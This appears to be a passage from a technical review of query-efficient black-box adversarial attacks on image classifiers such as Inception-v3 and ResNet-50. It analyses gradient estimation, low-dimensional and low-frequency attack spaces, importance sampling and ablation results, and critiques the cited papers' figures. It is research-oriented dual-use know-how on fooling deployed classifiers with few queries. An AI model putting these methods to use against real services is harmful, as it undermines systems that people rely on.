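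where θ is the angle between the step and the exact downhill direction. The squared cosine is therefore the fraction of a full gradient step's guaranteed progress that the attacker gets. For one random direction in d dimensions it averages 1/d, and for q directions about q/d, as long as q is much smaller than d. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical random direction is about 89 degrees away from the gradient. A step along it achieves 1/3,072 of the progress of a gradient step for two queries, whereas estimating the full gradient takes thousands.

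The same calculation applies to ZOO. If an attacker measures the slopes of q coordinates drawn at random, those coordinates contain on average a fraction q/d of the gradient's squared length, so the expected squared cosine is again q/d. ZOO uses two queries per coordinate and AutoZOOM uses q + 1 for q directions, so their query counts differ by at most a factor of two. This theory therefore can't explain why AutoZOOM needs at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO. One possible cause is ADAM, whose first step changes a variable by a fixed amount however small its slope is. With the same step size, AutoZOOM can move all 3,072 variables after two queries, while ZOO moves 128 after 256.

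### Least squares and the need for prior knowledge

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues examined whether a cleverer way of combining the measurements could improve on q/d. They treated the task as finding a unit vector with the largest expected inner product with the true gradient, given a limited number of queries.

Each measured slope is one linear equation in the unknown gradient g. Measuring along k directions gives k equations, written Ag = y, where each row of the matrix A is a direction and y lists the slopes. With k far below d, infinitely many gradients satisfy them. The least-squares method picks the shortest one, which is the projection of the true gradient onto the space that the measured directions span. NES skips that calculation and simply adds up the directions, each multiplied by its slope:

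least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

NES: Aᵀy

The two formulas differ only in the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹, which corrects for overlap between the directions. A few random directions in a very large space are almost at right angles to one another, so there is little overlap to correct. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − p, the inner product of the least-squares estimate with g exceeds that of NES by at most a quantity of order

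√( (k/d) · log³(k/p) ) · ‖g‖²

This bound tends to zero as d grows, but its constants make it uninformative at the sizes attackers use. For 100 queries and 300,000 dimensions, Ilyas and colleagues calculate that the gap is at most 5/4 of the squared gradient length, although it can never exceed 1 times that length. For 10 queries their bound is one half of the squared gradient length, but the least-squares inner product averages only 1/30,000 of it.

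The conclusion still holds, and a direct calculation supports it much better. With k random unit directions in d dimensions, least squares removes a fraction k/d of the squared error on average, and simple averaging with the best scaling removes k/(d + k − 1). For 100 directions in 300,000 dimensions, these fractions differ by about 0.03% of their value. The difference becomes large only as k approaches d. At k = d, least squares recovers the whole gradient, while simple averaging leaves about half of the squared error.

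Without prior knowledge of the gradient, an attacker can do no better than least squares. The measurements contain no information about the part of the gradient perpendicular to all the measured directions, and a guess about that part is as likely to hurt as to help. Ilyas and colleagues cite a formal version of this result: among estimates that fit all the measurements, the shortest has the smallest expected error.

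This optimality applies to a single gradient at a single image, so an attacker can still save queries by using prior knowledge. Ilyas and colleagues proposed reusing information from earlier steps, since successive gradients are similar, and grouping neighbouring pixels, since their slopes tend to be similar. They describe this use of prior knowledge as new, but ZOO's coarse grid had already relied on the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

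### When a smaller space pays

The squared cosine also shows how much of the gradient a smaller space must contain. Let the full space have p dimensions and the attack space m, and let s be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies inside the attack space. If the attacker measures q random directions within that space, they capture on average q/m of the part inside and nothing of the part outside. The expected squared cosine with the full gradient is therefore

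s · q/m in the smaller space, against q/p in the full space.

The smaller space is better when s exceeds m/p, and the gain is s · p/m. For ZOO's attack on Inception-v3, m is 3,072 and p is 268,203, so s must exceed 1.15%.

| Attack space | Share s of the gradient | Expected squared cosine, 100 directions | Relative to full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 268,203 dimensions | 100% | 0.037% | 1 |
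| 3,072 dimensions | 20% | 0.65% | 17.5 |
| 3,072 dimensions | 1.15% | 0.037% | 1 |
| 3,072 dimensions | 0.5% | 0.016% | 0.44 |

If the coarse grid contains 20% of the gradient, each query achieves about as much as 17 queries in the full space. If the grid contains only 0.5%, the attacker needs 2.3 times as many directions as it would in the full space.

A subspace chosen at random contains on average exactly m/p of the gradient, so restricting the search to it gains nothing. The whole benefit comes from knowing where the gradient is likely to lie, so dimension alone does not determine whether a reduction helps. This agrees with the result on least squares.

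The formula is exact for a space with perpendicular, equally long basis patterns, such as cosine waves. Bilinear interpolation does not meet this condition because neighbouring grid points affect overlapping patches, so random values on the grid produce more of the smoothest patterns and less of those that alternate from one grid point to the next. If the gradient inside the space is also mostly smooth, the gain is larger than the formula gives.

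The share s also changes during an attack, which gives a theoretical basis for ZOO's practice of enlarging the attack space in stages. As the attack approaches the best perturbation on the coarse grid, the slopes inside that space shrink to zero, but those outside it may not, so s eventually falls below the threshold. For two nested spaces with m₁ and m₂ variables, containing shares s₁ and s₂, the larger becomes the better choice once s₁/m₁ drops below s₂/m₂. Each of ZOO's enlargements multiplies the number of variables by four, so the larger space is better when s₁ is less than a quarter of s₂. Chen and colleagues enlarge the space only when the loss has almost stopped falling, which is probably too late by this measure.

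An attacker could check this with queries alone by comparing the average squared slope along random unit directions in each space, which equals s‖∇f‖²/m. Testing fifty directions in each space would take 200 queries with symmetric differences and would typically estimate each average to within about 20%. That is far fewer than the 512,000 queries in ZOO's first stage. But the comparison covers only the next step, and an attacker who wants the smallest possible distortion may have other reasons to leave the coarse grid.

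### The same rule with labels alone

*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) analysed subspaces for decision-based attacks. Its attack keeps the image on the boundary between the target class and the other classes. It nudges the image in B random directions and queries the model for the label each time. It then adds up the directions that gave the target class, subtracts the others, and uses the result as its gradient estimate.

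Under the assumption that the directions are perpendicular, the expected cosine between this estimate and the true gradient approaches

c · ρ · √(B/m)

as the nudges get smaller. Here ρ is the length of the gradient's projection onto the attack space divided by its full length, so s = ρ². The factor c lies between 2/π and 1, and in large spaces it is about 0.80. Squaring the expression gives roughly 0.64 · s · B/m, which leads to the same threshold, s > m/p. The factor 0.64 is the price of seeing only labels: about 1.6 times as many directions for the same squared cosine. A decision-based attack also needs queries to find the boundary and return to it after each step.

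Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem using 100 directions and images of 150,528 values. In the full space, the expected cosine is about 0.02. They report that a space one sixteenth as large reached ρ = 0.5, and say this raises the cosine to around 0.06. By their formula, it can't exceed 0.052, and with c at 0.80 it is 0.041. The smaller space therefore doubles the cosine and quadruples the squared cosine. This matches the rule, because s is 25%, four times the threshold of 6.25%.

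Their theorem also gives a lower bound on the cosine for nudges of finite size, which shows another advantage of small spaces. In a large space, a typical random direction is so close to perpendicular to the gradient that even slight curvature can flip the label the wrong way. At a nudge size where curvature could reverse any slope below 0.3% of the steepest, the guaranteed cosine is under 2% of its ideal value in the full space and about 69% in the smaller one. The 69% figure includes a correction for the smaller space's weaker slopes, which the published bound omits. Larger nudges are useful when a service rounds pixel values or scores.

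The theorem requires basis patterns that are perpendicular and equal in length. Of the three spaces that Li and colleagues tested, the one built from low-frequency cosine waves meets this requirement directly. Another uses bilinear interpolation, and its overlapping patterns don't meet the requirement, so the formula is only approximate for that space.

### Sampling some coordinates more often

Importance sampling can also increase progress per query, but its theory requires information that ZOO doesn't collect. Work on coordinate descent, including Nesterov's on very large problems, uses a constant Lᵢ for each coordinate i, the most that the loss's slope along that coordinate can change per unit of movement along it. With a suitable step, updating coordinate i lowers the loss by at least gᵢ²/(2Lᵢ), where gᵢ is the current slope along it.

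When the curvature limits Lᵢ are known but the slopes are not, a good choice is to draw each coordinate with probability proportional to Lᵢ. The expected decrease is then at least ‖g‖² divided by twice the sum of all the Lᵢ. Drawing coordinates evenly guarantees only ‖g‖² divided by twice the number of coordinates times the largest Lᵢ. The guarantee therefore improves by the ratio of the largest Lᵢ to the average Lᵢ. If a quarter of the coordinates have three times the curvature limit of the rest, the guaranteed progress doubles.

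If the current slopes gᵢ were known, always updating the coordinate with the largest gᵢ²/Lᵢ would work even better. In statistical importance sampling, which reweights the samples, the gradient estimate has the least random error when the sampling probabilities are proportional to |gᵢ|. In each case, the right probabilities depend on the slopes or curvatures at the current image.

ZOO instead chooses coordinates based on their past changes. With plain gradient steps and uniform sampling, past changes would be a reasonable guide to the current slopes, as long as the slopes persisted. They are a weaker guide with ADAM, and a coordinate that has already moved as far as it should has a large past change but a slope near zero. ZOO's Newton variant estimates curvatures but doesn't use them to choose coordinates. The sampling rule is therefore a heuristic, and none of these results guarantees that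 it works better than uniform sampling.

Importance sampling can also help less than a reduced attack space, unless the probabilities are very uneven. Suppose a quarter of the variables are each three times as likely to be drawn as the rest, so they receive half of the draws. If that quarter contains a share h of the gradient's squared length, each draw captures on average 0.67 + 1.33h times as much of the squared length as a draw with equal probabilities. Progress per draw is therefore unchanged when h is 25%, a third higher when h is 50%, and at most doubled. If the favored variables are in the wrong part of the image, the attack can lose up to a third of its progress per draw.

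### The low-rank argument

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that a very small attack space must always exist. They took the idea from a technique for fine-tuning language models that restricts the updates to a small number of dimensions, and set out to prove that adversarial perturbations have a similar structure.

For a network with C classes and d input values, the Jacobian J(x) has C rows, each containing the slopes of one class's logit with respect to every input value. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss computed from the logits is Jᵀv, a weighted sum of those rows. The gradient therefore lies in a space of at most C dimensions. For Inception-v3, C is 1,000 and d is 268,203.

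For an untargeted attack, Liu and colleagues go further and replace the network with its linear approximation around the image. Let w be the row for the closest rival class minus the row for the correct class, and let M be the gap between their logits. The smallest perturbation that closes the gap is

δ* = M · w / ‖w‖²

which lies in the same space.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't give an attacker a space to search. Any single vector lies in a one-dimensional space, the line through it, and the formula for δ* describes such a line. To find that line, the attacker must find the gradient, which is the original problem. Knowing that the gradient lies in some unknown 1,000-dimensional space doesn't help much more, because the attacker still doesn't know which perturbations to try.

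CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the gradient at any image lies in a space of at most ten dimensions. An attacker who knew that space could measure the entire gradient with 20 queries, whereas measuring it one coordinate at a time takes 6,144.

The Jacobian also differs between images and can change as the attack modifies an image. Each gradient step lies in a space of at most C dimensions, but successive steps can lie in different spaces, so the final perturbation need not lie in any one of them. The proof also does not show that different images share the same space.

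Liu and colleagues address this by assuming that different networks have similar spaces. They collect a reference model's gradients on other images and use them to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. The attacker then searches the compressed space. In terms of the s > m/p rule, the reference model supplies prior knowledge about where the target's gradient lies. The low-rank proof doesn't show whether that knowledge is good enough, so this has to be tested by experiment.

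Their supporting measurements appear to use "rank" in another sense. They treat each colour channel as a matrix of pixels and examine its singular values, which show how well a few combinations of row and column patterns can reproduce the image. When they kept only the top 20% of the singular values of perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack, the median L2 distortion was 2.44, close to the original 2.27. But a perturbation can have low rank as a matrix without belonging to any small space known in advance. For example, a perturbation that changes one pixel needs only one column pattern and one row pattern, and such perturbations together span the entire image space.

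## Measurements made with full access to the network

Whether a smaller attack space helps depends on s, the share of the gradient's squared length that the space contains. A black-box attacker can't see s, but a researcher with full access to the network can measure it or run a white-box attack inside the space. On ImageNet networks, these measurements mostly support searching a coarse space, with weaker support for importance sampling. They also show that a space can be too small.

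### The cosine transform and low-frequency noise

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, built their attack space with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform rewrites each colour channel as a sum of cosine waves. For a channel X of d × d pixels, the strength of the wave with frequencies j and k is

V(j, k) = N(j) · N(k) · Σ X(a, b) · cos[π(a + ½)j/d] · cos[π(b + ½)k/d]

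where the sum runs over all rows a and columns b, N(0) is √(1/d), and N is √(2/d) for every other frequency. V(0, 0) captures the channel's average brightness, and higher values of j and k belong to patterns that alternate faster. Because the waves are perpendicular and equally long, the transform preserves L2 distance.

Guo and colleagues form a low-frequency subspace by keeping only the waves whose two frequencies are both below rd, where d is the image's width in pixels and r is a ratio between 0 and 1. With r = 1/8, a 224 × 224 colour image keeps 28 × 28 waves in each of three channels, or 2,352 of its 150,528 variables, and the highest-frequency wave takes about eight pixels to go from light to dark. Guo and colleagues expected networks to be sensitive to these patterns because low frequencies carry most of a photograph's content.

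Their first test needs no gradients. They added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier from 2015, then misclassified them. The noise had the same L2 length in every subspace, so only its frequencies differed. Noise drawn from all frequencies fooled the network least often, and the success rate peaked near r = 1/8.

For small perturbations, this test effectively measures s/m. Random noise of length ρ in a space of m dimensions typically changes the loss by about ρ‖∇f‖√(s/m), so the best space is the one with the most squared gradient per variable. If the gradient grew steadily stronger towards the lowest frequencies, the smallest space would always do best. The peak at 1/8 suggests that ResNet-50 reacts less to the lowest frequencies, such as a uniform change in brightness, than to slightly higher ones. Noise has to be much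 larger than an optimized perturbation to fool the network, so the linear formula is only a rough guide.

### How small the space can be

Guo and colleagues then ran Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack inside the same spaces. At each step they applied the cosine transform to the gradient and dropped every frequency outside the space. The last column gives their mean squared errors converted to L2 lengths.

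| Ratio r | Variables | Success rate | Mean squared error, relative to full space | Equivalent L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 2.05 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.5 | 3.23 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 5.8 | 4.92 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 5.6 | 4.85 |

With 1.6% of the variables, the attack still succeeded on every image. Guo and colleagues call these perturbations near-optimal, which is somewhat overstated because the squared error was 2.5 times as large, although the L2 distortion grew by only about 60%.

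The last two rows show that reducing the number of variables further weakens the attack. With 147 variables, the attacker controls a 7 × 7 set of waves in each channel. The attack failed on almost half of the images even with exact gradients, so more queries would not have helped. The mean error is slightly lower at 147 variables than at 588, probably because it covers only the successful attacks, which are on the easier images.

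ZOO's smallest space has 3,072 variables, a little more than the 2,352 that were enough here. This is good evidence for the choice Chen and colleagues made in 2017, though the measurement was made on another network and used cosine waves instead of bilinear interpolation. It also seems to cover only untargeted attacks. A targeted attack has to reach one particular class, so it may need a larger space than an attack that can settle for any wrong answer.

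*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) provides a baseline for these figures. It also tested attacks on a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but let each attack change only a random selection of the input values. The attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box method that takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the perturbation within a size limit ε. When ε limited the L2 distortion, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε · √(m/p), where m is the number of values the attack could change and p is the total number of input values. An attacker confined to a random 1/64 of the values therefore needs about eight times the L2 distortion to succeed as often as one who can change everything. In the low-frequency space of the same size, the factor was 1.6.

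That comparison gives an estimate of s under the linear approximation. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap between two classes is longer by a factor of 1/√s when confined to a space that holds a share s of the squared gradient. A squared error 2.5 times as large therefore corresponds to a share of about 40%, compared with 1.6% for a random space. The estimate is rough because the attack takes many steps along a curved boundary, and it looks high beside the 25% that Li and colleagues reported for a space four times as large. Even a share of 10%, however, would be more than six times the threshold.

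Random selections do worse when the limit applies to the largest change in any one value, as in L-infinity attacks. Godfrey and colleagues found that success then depended on ε · m/p, so an attacker with 1/64 of the values needs a limit 64 times as large for the same success. The linear model explains this, because the possible change in the loss under an L-infinity limit is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, and a random 1/64 of the values contributes 1/64 of that sum.

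### Neighbouring pixels and successive steps

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues measured how similar neighbouring slopes are. They took the true gradients for 5,000 ImageNet photographs, divided each into tiles of k × k pixels, replaced every slope in a tile with the tile's average, and computed the cosine similarity between the result and the original gradient. They describe this similarity as relatively high even for large tiles.

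How high the cosine needs to be depends on the tile size. Averaging over tiles projects the gradient onto the space of images that are constant within each tile, so the cosine is exactly √s. For tiles k pixels wide, that space has 1/k² of the dimensions of the full space, and a query achieves more there when the cosine exceeds 1/k. For the six-pixel tiles that Ilyas and colleagues chose for their attack, the threshold is only 0.17, and a cosine of 0.5 would mean that each query achieves nine times as much as in the full space.

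They also compared true gradients at successive steps of the NES attack. Averaged over 1,000 images, the cosine between consecutive gradients was typically about 0.9. Gradients remained clearly correlated even when a single step was as long as the total L2 distortion that such attacks usually allow. An attacker who knew the old gradient exactly could reuse it and get 81% of the guaranteed progress of a fresh one, without making any new queries.

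A black-box attacker only has an estimate of the old gradient, and most of its error carries over to the new one. If successive gradients have a cosine of 0.9 and the error is unrelated to how the gradient changes, an estimate with a cosine of 0.2 to the old gradient has a cosine of about 0.18 to the new one. The attacker can therefore add new measurements to the old estimate instead of starting again. Old measurements become less useful with each step, however. If each step changes the gradient in a new direction, the cosine between the original gradient and the current one falls to about 0.35 after ten steps.

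In the last stage of ZOO's bagel run, ADAM's averages go back thousands of iterations, so a high cosine between neighbouring steps doesn't justify using them. Clearing the averages after the first successful attack looks sensible.

### How many signs have to be right

In the single-step experiment in *Prior Convictions*, correct signs for a random 20% of the values fooled the network on more than 60% of the images. Each value could change by 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255. In the linear approximation, the effects of the values with random signs cancel out almost completely, so the 20% with correct signs raise the loss by a fifth as much as a fully correct step would. A fully correct step of 0.01, about 2.5 brightness levels, would raise it by the same amount. The result therefore depends on the large size limit as well as on how easily poor estimates fool the network. The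 reported rate counts all misclassified images among 1,000 chosen at random, so it may include some that the network gets wrong without an attack.

Ilyas and colleagues plotted a second curve that bears on importance sampling. For this "top-k" attack, they supplied the correct signs for the k percent of coordinates with the steepest slopes, rather than for a random k percent. The attack therefore uses exact information that ZOO can only estimate from past changes, so its lead over the "random-k" attack is an upper limit on how much better sampling could improve a step of this kind.

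In theory, choosing the steepest coordinates should have a large advantage over choosing at random. If the slopes followed a normal distribution, the steepest 20% would account for 44% of the sum of absolute slopes, more than twice the share of a random 20%, and the steepest 30% would account for 58%. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the experiment on ImageNet and extended it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. On all three, correct signs for the steepest 30% produced a misclassification rate of about 70%, not far above the 60% that Ilyas and colleagues reached with a random 20%, even though the rise in the loss should be nearly three times as large. The experiment can't separate good choices of coordinates from poor ones very well, because even a weak attack succeeds on many images when the limit is 0.05. A smaller limit would have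 separated them better.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also found that many coordinates have slopes of similar size, which reduces what an attacker gains by ranking them. Still, fairly ordinary variation in slope size would leave some room for importance sampling in an L2 attack, where progress depends on squared slopes. If the slopes followed a normal distribution, the steepest 20% would account for about 65% of the gradient's squared length, so an attacker with a perfect ranking would make 3.2 times as much progress per draw as one choosing coordinates at random. ZOO has no such ranking and instead raises the probability of sampling whole regions, which helps only if steep slopes cluster in the same parts of the image. Neither experiment tested whether they do.

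Much greater savings would be possible if the gradient were sparse, meaning that nearly all of it lay in a few coordinates of some known basis. An attacker could then use compressive sensing, which reconstructs a sparse signal from far fewer measurements than it has values, without knowing in advance which values are large. Ilyas and colleagues tested for sparsity on Inception-v3 by calculating how much of the gradient's length the largest components hold, again for 5,000 photographs. They tried individual pixels, wavelets (short, localized waves) and a basis fitted to the gradients by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The gradients were not significantly sparse in any of the three.

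This is consistent with the results on low frequencies, because compressive sensing needs the gradient to be much more concentrated than a reduced attack space does. A low-frequency space that holds 40% of the gradient in 1.6% of the dimensions is excellent for reducing the attack space, but compressive sensing would still fail because it can't recover the other 60%. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another basis might do better, but they found no sign of one.

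### Singular values

Liu and colleagues' low-rank proof does not show whether different images share a small space, a question they left to experiment. Their main measurements are of the images' singular values instead. For 1,000 images on each network, they examined how PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack changed these values. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet, and about 80% were on a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart.

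Liu and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner perturbations had a median L2 distortion of 2.44 when rebuilt from the top 20% of singular values, compared with 2.27 for the originals. Removing singular values from a matrix always lowers its L2 norm, so they presumably enlarged the rebuilt perturbations or ran the attack again until these fooled the network, but they don't describe that step. If so, the removed parts contributed little to the attack, because perturbations without them only had to be 7% larger.

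Even in a 224 × 224 matrix of pure random noise, the top 20% of singular values account for about 54% of the squared length. Adversarial perturbations do seem more concentrated than that, but comparing them with 20% instead of 54% would exaggerate the difference.

Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024), in *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, give clearer evidence for the same property. They compared ordinary PGD with a version that searched only for low-rank perturbations from the start, at equal L2 distortion on 5,000 images. Ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 to 0.3%. With perturbations limited to 10% of full rank, the accuracy was 1.7%, and with 20% it was 1.0%. The limit weakened the attack more on networks trained to resist attacks. On one, accuracy was 30.4% under ordinary PGD and 35.5% under the 10% limit.

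These percentages are misleading for a query attacker. A 224 × 224 matrix with 20% of full rank still has about 18,000 free parameters, or 36% of the 50,176 in the whole channel, because the attacker must choose the row and column patterns as well as their strengths. A white-box attack gets good patterns for each image from the gradient, while a black-box attacker has to find them by trial and error.

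Liu and colleagues tested a shared space in one comparison. They applied principal component analysis to another network's gradients on 9,000 photographs and restricted a black-box attack to the top 9,024 components. The restricted attack performed about as well as the unrestricted one. A learned nonlinear space worked much better. The linear space's failure to improve the attack fits the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that principal components don't make gradients sparse.

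### The dispute over frequency

Guo and colleagues' results could mean that low frequencies are special or that any reduction in the number of variables helps. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) separated these explanations by comparing spaces of equal size built from low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. This control was the largest difference from earlier work. A typical space kept 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 waves in each channel, or 18%. The attack was a version of PGD with momentum, tested on 1,000 images.

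The low-frequency space beat the other three throughout, and restricting the attack to high frequencies brought no comparable gain. Shrinking the space therefore helps only if the right space is chosen, as the s > m/p rule predicts. Sharma and colleagues saw the same pattern when they instead shrank and enlarged the perturbation with bilinear interpolation, as ZOO does.

The other result seems to count against low-frequency attacks. On NasNet, a standard undefended network, even the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one, and low frequencies gave an advantage only on defended models. This is a reason for caution about restricting white-box attacks, but it is weak evidence about query efficiency. A white-box attacker receives the whole gradient without querying each direction, so any restriction discards part of it. A black-box attacker has to spend queries on each direction,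 and may gain far more from searching fewer directions than it loses by giving up part of the gradient. The relevant quantity is therefore s for the white-box attacker and s/m for the black-box attacker.

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that the link between vulnerability and frequency depends on the dataset. They applied the cosine transform to the gradients of ResNet-18 networks. With CIFAR-10 the gradients were strongest at high frequencies, whereas with ImageNet and its smaller version TinyImageNet they were strongest at low to middle frequencies. A second architecture showed the same difference. When they restricted attacks to one frequency at a time, high-frequency attacks were the most effective on the standard CIFAR-10 network.

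Sharma and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10, though against a network hardened by training on adversarial examples. Their white-box attack succeeded on 54.6% of images with all 32 × 32 waves, 46.4% with 16 × 16, and 26.5% with 4 × 4. A coarse attack space is therefore sensible for photographs of ordinary size, but much less clearly so for images as small as CIFAR-10's. Chen and colleagues' 2017 attack used a coarse space only for larger images and searched the full image on CIFAR-10.

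These studies also use "low" for very different ranges of frequencies. Maiya and colleagues distinguish 64 frequencies and call roughly the lower half of them low. Guo and colleagues got their best results in a space with 1/64 of the variables. Gradients that are strong at what Maiya and colleagues call low to middle frequencies could therefore lie mostly outside that space.

Newer studies disagree about how much the architecture matters. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered the higher frequencies out of finished adversarial images made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The attack's effect came mainly from middle and high frequencies on convolutional networks, which include ResNet and Inception, and from low and middle frequencies on vision transformers. The TinyImageNet result is hard to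 reconcile with that of Maiya and colleagues, who found low to middle frequencies dominant on convolutional networks too.

The method may explain some of the disagreement. Filtering shows which parts of one perturbation made it effective, but an attack restricted to low frequencies from the start might have succeeded with a different perturbation. Attacks under an L-infinity limit also tend to use only the signs of the gradient, and Maiya and colleagues point out that taking signs turns some low-frequency information into high frequencies. The finished perturbation can therefore have more high-frequency content than the gradient used to compute it.

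*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that PGD perturbations for a standard ImageNet transformer, ViT-B/16, relied less on high frequencies than those for its CIFAR-10 counterpart, which agrees with Maiya and colleagues. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) covers vision-language models, which answer questions about images. PGD succeeded on 79% of 400 examples when restricted to low frequencies and on 82% when restricted to high ones, so successful perturbations evidently exist in both bands. An attacker with a query limit needs to know which band holds more of the gradient per variable, and that can't be determined from success rates this high.

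### Finding the directions with queries

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) defines the fooling rate of a subspace as the share of test examples that the best possible attacker could push across the decision boundary using perturbations within the subspace and under a size limit. White-box attacks give a lower bound on that rate. A black-box attack must also find the perturbation, so a search with 10,000 queries can fail even in a subspace with a fooling rate of 100%.

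Carlini and Wagner's attack had the exact gradient at every step. For a black-box attacker searching the 2,352-variable space on ResNet-50, measuring one full gradient inside that space with symmetric differences takes 4,704 queries, so a limit of 10,000 allows two such steps. With 100 random directions, a step takes only 200 queries. If the space holds 40% of the squared gradient, each estimate then captures about 1.7% of the squared gradient on average, compared with 0.07% in the full space. Matching the guaranteed progress of one white-box step along the full gradient would take roughly 60 of these steps, or 12,000 queries, which is over the limit.

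By that calculation, the smaller space should make each query about 26 times as effective. In actual black-box attacks, Guo and colleagues report using only two to four times fewer queries, partly because one of their attacks used a much larger space. The share s can also fall during an attack, and none of the measurements of low-frequency content tracked it during a query-limited search.

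## Ablations: the same attack with and without each part

In an ablation, researchers rerun an attack with one part removed or replaced and compare the query counts. This tests the savings from a smaller attack space more directly than white-box measurements, which can show that the space holds much of the gradient but not how many queries an attacker saves by searching there. Ablations of smaller attack spaces now cover thousands of images, but the evidence for enlarging the space in stages and for importance sampling still comes mostly from 2017 tests on one photograph.

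### ZOO's test on one photograph

The photograph is the bagel that ZOO had to turn into a grand piano. Chen and colleagues ran the full method for 20,000 iterations, then left out one technique at a time. At 256 queries per iteration, the results were:

| Run | First success, iteration | Queries to first success | Final L2 distortion | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.90 million | 3.425 | 11.7 |
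| No enlargement in stages | None | More than 5.12 million | – | 62.4 |
| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 4.46 million | 3.635 | 13.2 |
| No ADAM reset | 15,227 | 3.90 million | 3.479 | 12.1 |

With importance sampling, the attack first succeeded 2,176 iterations earlier, which saved about 557,000 queries, or 12.5%. According to Chen and colleagues, the difference showed mainly after iteration 10,000, when the attack space grew to 128 × 128 × 3. From that point, the attack needed 5,227 iterations to succeed with importance sampling and 7,403 without it. The final distortion was also 6% lower, partly because the faster run had 4,773 iterations left to reduce its distortion and the slower one had 2,597.

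Each row is a single run, and ZOO draws its coordinates at random, so different draws would have changed when the attack first succeeded. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether a difference of 2,176 iterations is more than ordinary variation. The ADAM comparison is cleaner because both runs first succeeded at the same iteration, so they evidently used the same draws until then and differed only afterwards, but the reset lowered the distortion by just 1.6%.

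The run without stages gives the most dramatic result and is the hardest to interpret. Its loss started at about 120 and had fallen by only about half after 5.12 million queries. Chen and colleagues blame the large attack space but don't state its size. If the run searched a fixed 128 × 128 × 3 space, each variable received about 52 updates, twice as many as in the last stage of the successful run, and the failure would be good evidence that a coarse start helps. If it searched the full input, each value received fewer than ten updates, and the failure mainly shows that ZOO needs a smaller space.

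According to the paper, each ablation run left out one technique and kept the others, which suggests that the run without enlargement still used a reduced space. The instructions for IBM's *ZOO-Attack*, the published code, suggest instead that it used the full input. In the command for the bagel run, a single option switches on both the smaller space and its enlargement, so removing that option presumably gives the full input.

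Importance sampling may also have contributed to the failure. The published code turns it on by default for ImageNet, and if it started at the first iteration, it would have excluded many regions before the attack had tried them.

The choice of image also biases the ablation. Chen and colleagues picked the bagel photograph because ZOO had failed on it in the smallest attack space, so it was more likely than most images to benefit from a larger space. In the broader untargeted test, 88.9% of attacks succeeded without any enlargement. The bagel result shows that the full method can succeed on a hard image, but not how much each technique helps on average.

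### AutoZOOM changes the search and keeps the space

AutoZOOM's main experiment fixed the attack space at 3,072 variables and varied how the attack searched it. Tu and colleagues ran four targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet photographs against Inception-v3. Two were versions of ZOO, which estimated 128 slopes per iteration with 256 queries. The other two were versions of AutoZOOM, which estimated the slope along one random direction per iteration with two queries. All four passed their estimates to ADAM with the same initial step size.

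One version of each attack enlarged the perturbation with bilinear interpolation. The other used the decoder of an autoencoder, the half that turns compressed data back into a full-size image. Tu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about 9,000 photographs, without querying the model under attack. The idea came from the observation that successful perturbations often contain a faint pattern resembling the target class, so a decoder trained to reconstruct photographs might also produce useful perturbations.

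All four attacks also adjusted the constant c. It started at 10, increased tenfold after every 1,000 iterations without a success, and halved every 1,000 iterations once the attack had succeeded. ZOO could run for up to 20,000 iterations (5.12 million queries), and AutoZOOM for up to 100,000 iterations with a budget of 200,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries to first success | Same figure in iterations | Approximate L2 distortion at first success |
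|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, bilinear | 76% | 2,226,405 | 8,697 | 3.4 |
| ZOO, autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | 6,207 | 6.8 |
| AutoZOOM, bilinear | 100% | 14,229 | 7,114 | 5.8 |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 6,763 | 6.0 |

The last column is converted from the "per pixel" distortion that Tu and colleagues report, which seems to be the squared L2 distortion divided by the number of input values. On that reading, ZOO's average is 3.4, close to the 3.425 on the bagel image.

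AutoZOOM with bilinear interpolation used 99.4% fewer queries than ZOO with the same interpolation. Both attacks searched the same 3,072 variables, so the smaller space can't explain the difference. From the fourth column, the difference seems to come from the number of queries per iteration. The two attacks needed a similar number of iterations, but ZOO used 128 times as many queries in each one. ZOO's better estimates did not reduce the number of iterations enough to offset this.

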